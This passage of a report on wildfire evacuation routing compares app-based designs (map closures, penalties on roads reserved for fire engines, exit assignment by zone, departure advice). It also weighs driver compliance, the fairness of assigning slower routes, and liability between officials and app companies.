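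Advice given only through an app can't reduce clearance time as much. About 12 percent of evacuees in the California surveys followed GPS directions. If an app sent all these drivers to B and everyone else used A, clearance would still take 2.64 hours. Officials would need signs, alerts and officers to reach the rest.

*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) addresses the case where planners don't know beforehand what share of drivers will follow route advice. People who doubt the advice fall back on familiar roads, which often lead to the same few corridors and recreate the jam the advice was meant to prevent. The planner issues new recommendations at regular intervals but learns about incidents only through unreliable reports, so a low traffic count at exit B is hard to interpret. Officials should assign more drivers to B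 if the count is low because people are ignoring the advice, but fewer if a crash is blocking the road.

Compliance may matter less when the assignments are more precise. *Evacuee Compliance Behavior Analysis using High Resolution Demographic Information* compared assignments based on conventional planning zones with ones based on much finer population data. Compliance affected efficiency with the conventional zones but made no significant difference with the finer data. In the flood simulation by Pel and colleagues, however, fewer vehicles escaped as compliance fell. The water closed roads on a fixed schedule in that simulation, so a driver who left late or took the wrong road could be trapped.

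### Four ways to build a plan into an app

The designs below change different parts of a trip, and officials could combine them.

| Design | Effect on the driver | Data needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close roads in the app's map | The app never uses the road | Place, direction, start and end of each closure | Simulations cover closures, but not a road reserved for fire engines |
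| Add penalties to reserved roads | The app uses the road only to avoid a long delay | Live traffic, the needs of fire crews and a suitable penalty | Untested proposal |
| Assign exits by zone | The app chooses only the way to the assigned exit | Cars per zone, exit capacities and a fire forecast | Simulations of assignment, none with a commercial app |
| Advise when to leave | The driver sets out earlier or later | Fire forecast, preparation times and expected traffic | Mixed results for phasing; untested as app advice |

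Agencies can already send road closures to Waze and Google Maps. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes an app that combines fire perimeters, evacuation areas, places with potential fire danger and reported hazards into one forbidden region, then looks for the shortest route that avoids this region and ends at a shelter. If it finds none, the app tells the user and sends emergency instructions by chat.

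This rule works for drivers who are passing by, but applied strictly, it would reject every route out for evacuees, whose homes are inside the evacuation area. In the Woodacre Bowl simulation, the fire covers the evacuation road, and people have to drive toward the fire before they can escape. The software needs an exception for evacuees, and someone has to decide how close to the fire it can route them. Closing a safe road also lengthens trips, as the exit-closure test in Paradise showed.

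Adding a time penalty to a road reserved for fire engines keeps evacuees off it unless the main road is severely jammed. For example, if the main road out takes 35 minutes and the reserved road takes 20, a 20-minute penalty makes the app count the reserved road as 40 minutes and send evacuees along the main road. The app starts sending evacuees along the reserved road once the main road takes more than 40 minutes.

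If the penalty is too small, evacuees fill the road before the fire engines arrive, while a very large penalty has the same effect as closing the road. If every phone uses the same threshold, all the app users may switch roads at once, so the app would have to stagger the change or limit how many drivers it redirects. Pel and colleagues used similar penalties, as did Robinson and Khattak, but to represent drivers' reluctance to leave official routes. None of the simulations here applies such penalties in a navigation app.

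In theory, penalties could also produce the system optimum, which minimizes total travel time. Each road's penalty would equal the delay that one more car causes everyone else, f × t′(f), where f is the road's traffic flow and t(f) is its travel time. The app would then choose routes with the lowest total of travel time and penalties. An evacuation planner might care more about exposure to the hazard, and would then need different penalties.

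Mill Valley's final plan assigns an exit to traffic from Camino Alto, using lanes and officers instead of an app. *Global Optimization of Emergency Evacuation Assignments* reports a gain of more than 60 percent from optimized destinations, which officials can implement by telling people where to go. An assignment is also simple enough for a household to remember without a phone.

A plan that assigns each zone an exit fails when fire closes that exit or when one zone has far more cars than expected. An app could then send drivers to another exit, but only if officials have given it permission and a list of acceptable alternatives. Otherwise it might keep sending people to a closed or overloaded exit.

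**Departure advice.** An app could tell a household to leave now or to wait 20 minutes. The Marin results show why the length of the wait has to be based on the fire forecast. People may ignore a request to wait. KLD's Berkeley simulation assumed that many would leave early, and phasing departures made the evacuation longer.

Advising people to leave before an official order is less risky, because nobody has to wait near a fire. The Berkeley Scanner's *In Berkeley disasters, early evacuation is key* (2025) presents early departure as the main lesson of the city's study, which also found areas prone to gridlock around the university and north of Ohlone Park. Households that left hours earlier would free road space for those who couldn't. But repeated false alarms might make people less willing to leave the next time.

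### Fairness and responsibility

A routing system that serves the whole town may have to give some drivers a slower route. Suppose it sends 100 drivers on a road that takes them ten minutes longer, and this saves 1,000 others five minutes each. The net saving is 4,000 minutes. If all 1,100 drivers had the same chance of getting the slower road, each could expect to save about 3.6 minutes on average, so they would have reason to agree to the policy in advance.

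In practice, some drivers are more likely than others to be assigned the slow road. Residents of the same street may be sent that way in every evacuation because of where they live, while drivers who ignore the app benefit without taking the detour. The extra ten minutes of driving may also bring someone closer to the fire. A detour that raises one person's risk of death to lower other people's is much harder to justify than one that only adds time on a safe road, especially if the app doesn't disclose the risk.

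Borgwardt and colleagues describe a compromise called the constrained system optimum, which assigns the best routes for the whole group from those acceptable for each driver, such as routes no more than a set number of minutes longer than the shortest path. *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness* (2026), which plans evacuation routes and relief supplies together, compared this approach with letting evacuees choose their own routes. The assigned routes gave shorter evacuations and left less demand for supplies unmet at every tested balance between the two goals. Central routing can therefore still help when detours are limited. For a wildfire, a similar limit on exposure would protect drivers better than a limit on extra minutes alone.

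Fairness also affects whether the plan works, because drivers who suspect that an app is giving them a slower route to help others may go back to the road they know. An app could reduce this risk by showing how much longer the route will take and why officials want people to use it. No simulation covered here tests whether drivers would accept such a message.

These studies don't examine who is legally liable if a driver dies on an assigned route. One reasonable division would make officials liable for the priorities they set, such as which road to reserve and which zone to hold back, and the app company liable for applying them correctly and on time. Both would have to record each instruction and when it reached drivers, or nobody could tell afterwards whether the error was in the plan or the software.

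Waze asks drivers to use their own judgment, which is fair when the app is meant to find their fastest way out. That request is a weaker defense if Waze sends drivers onto a slower road to help others without telling them.
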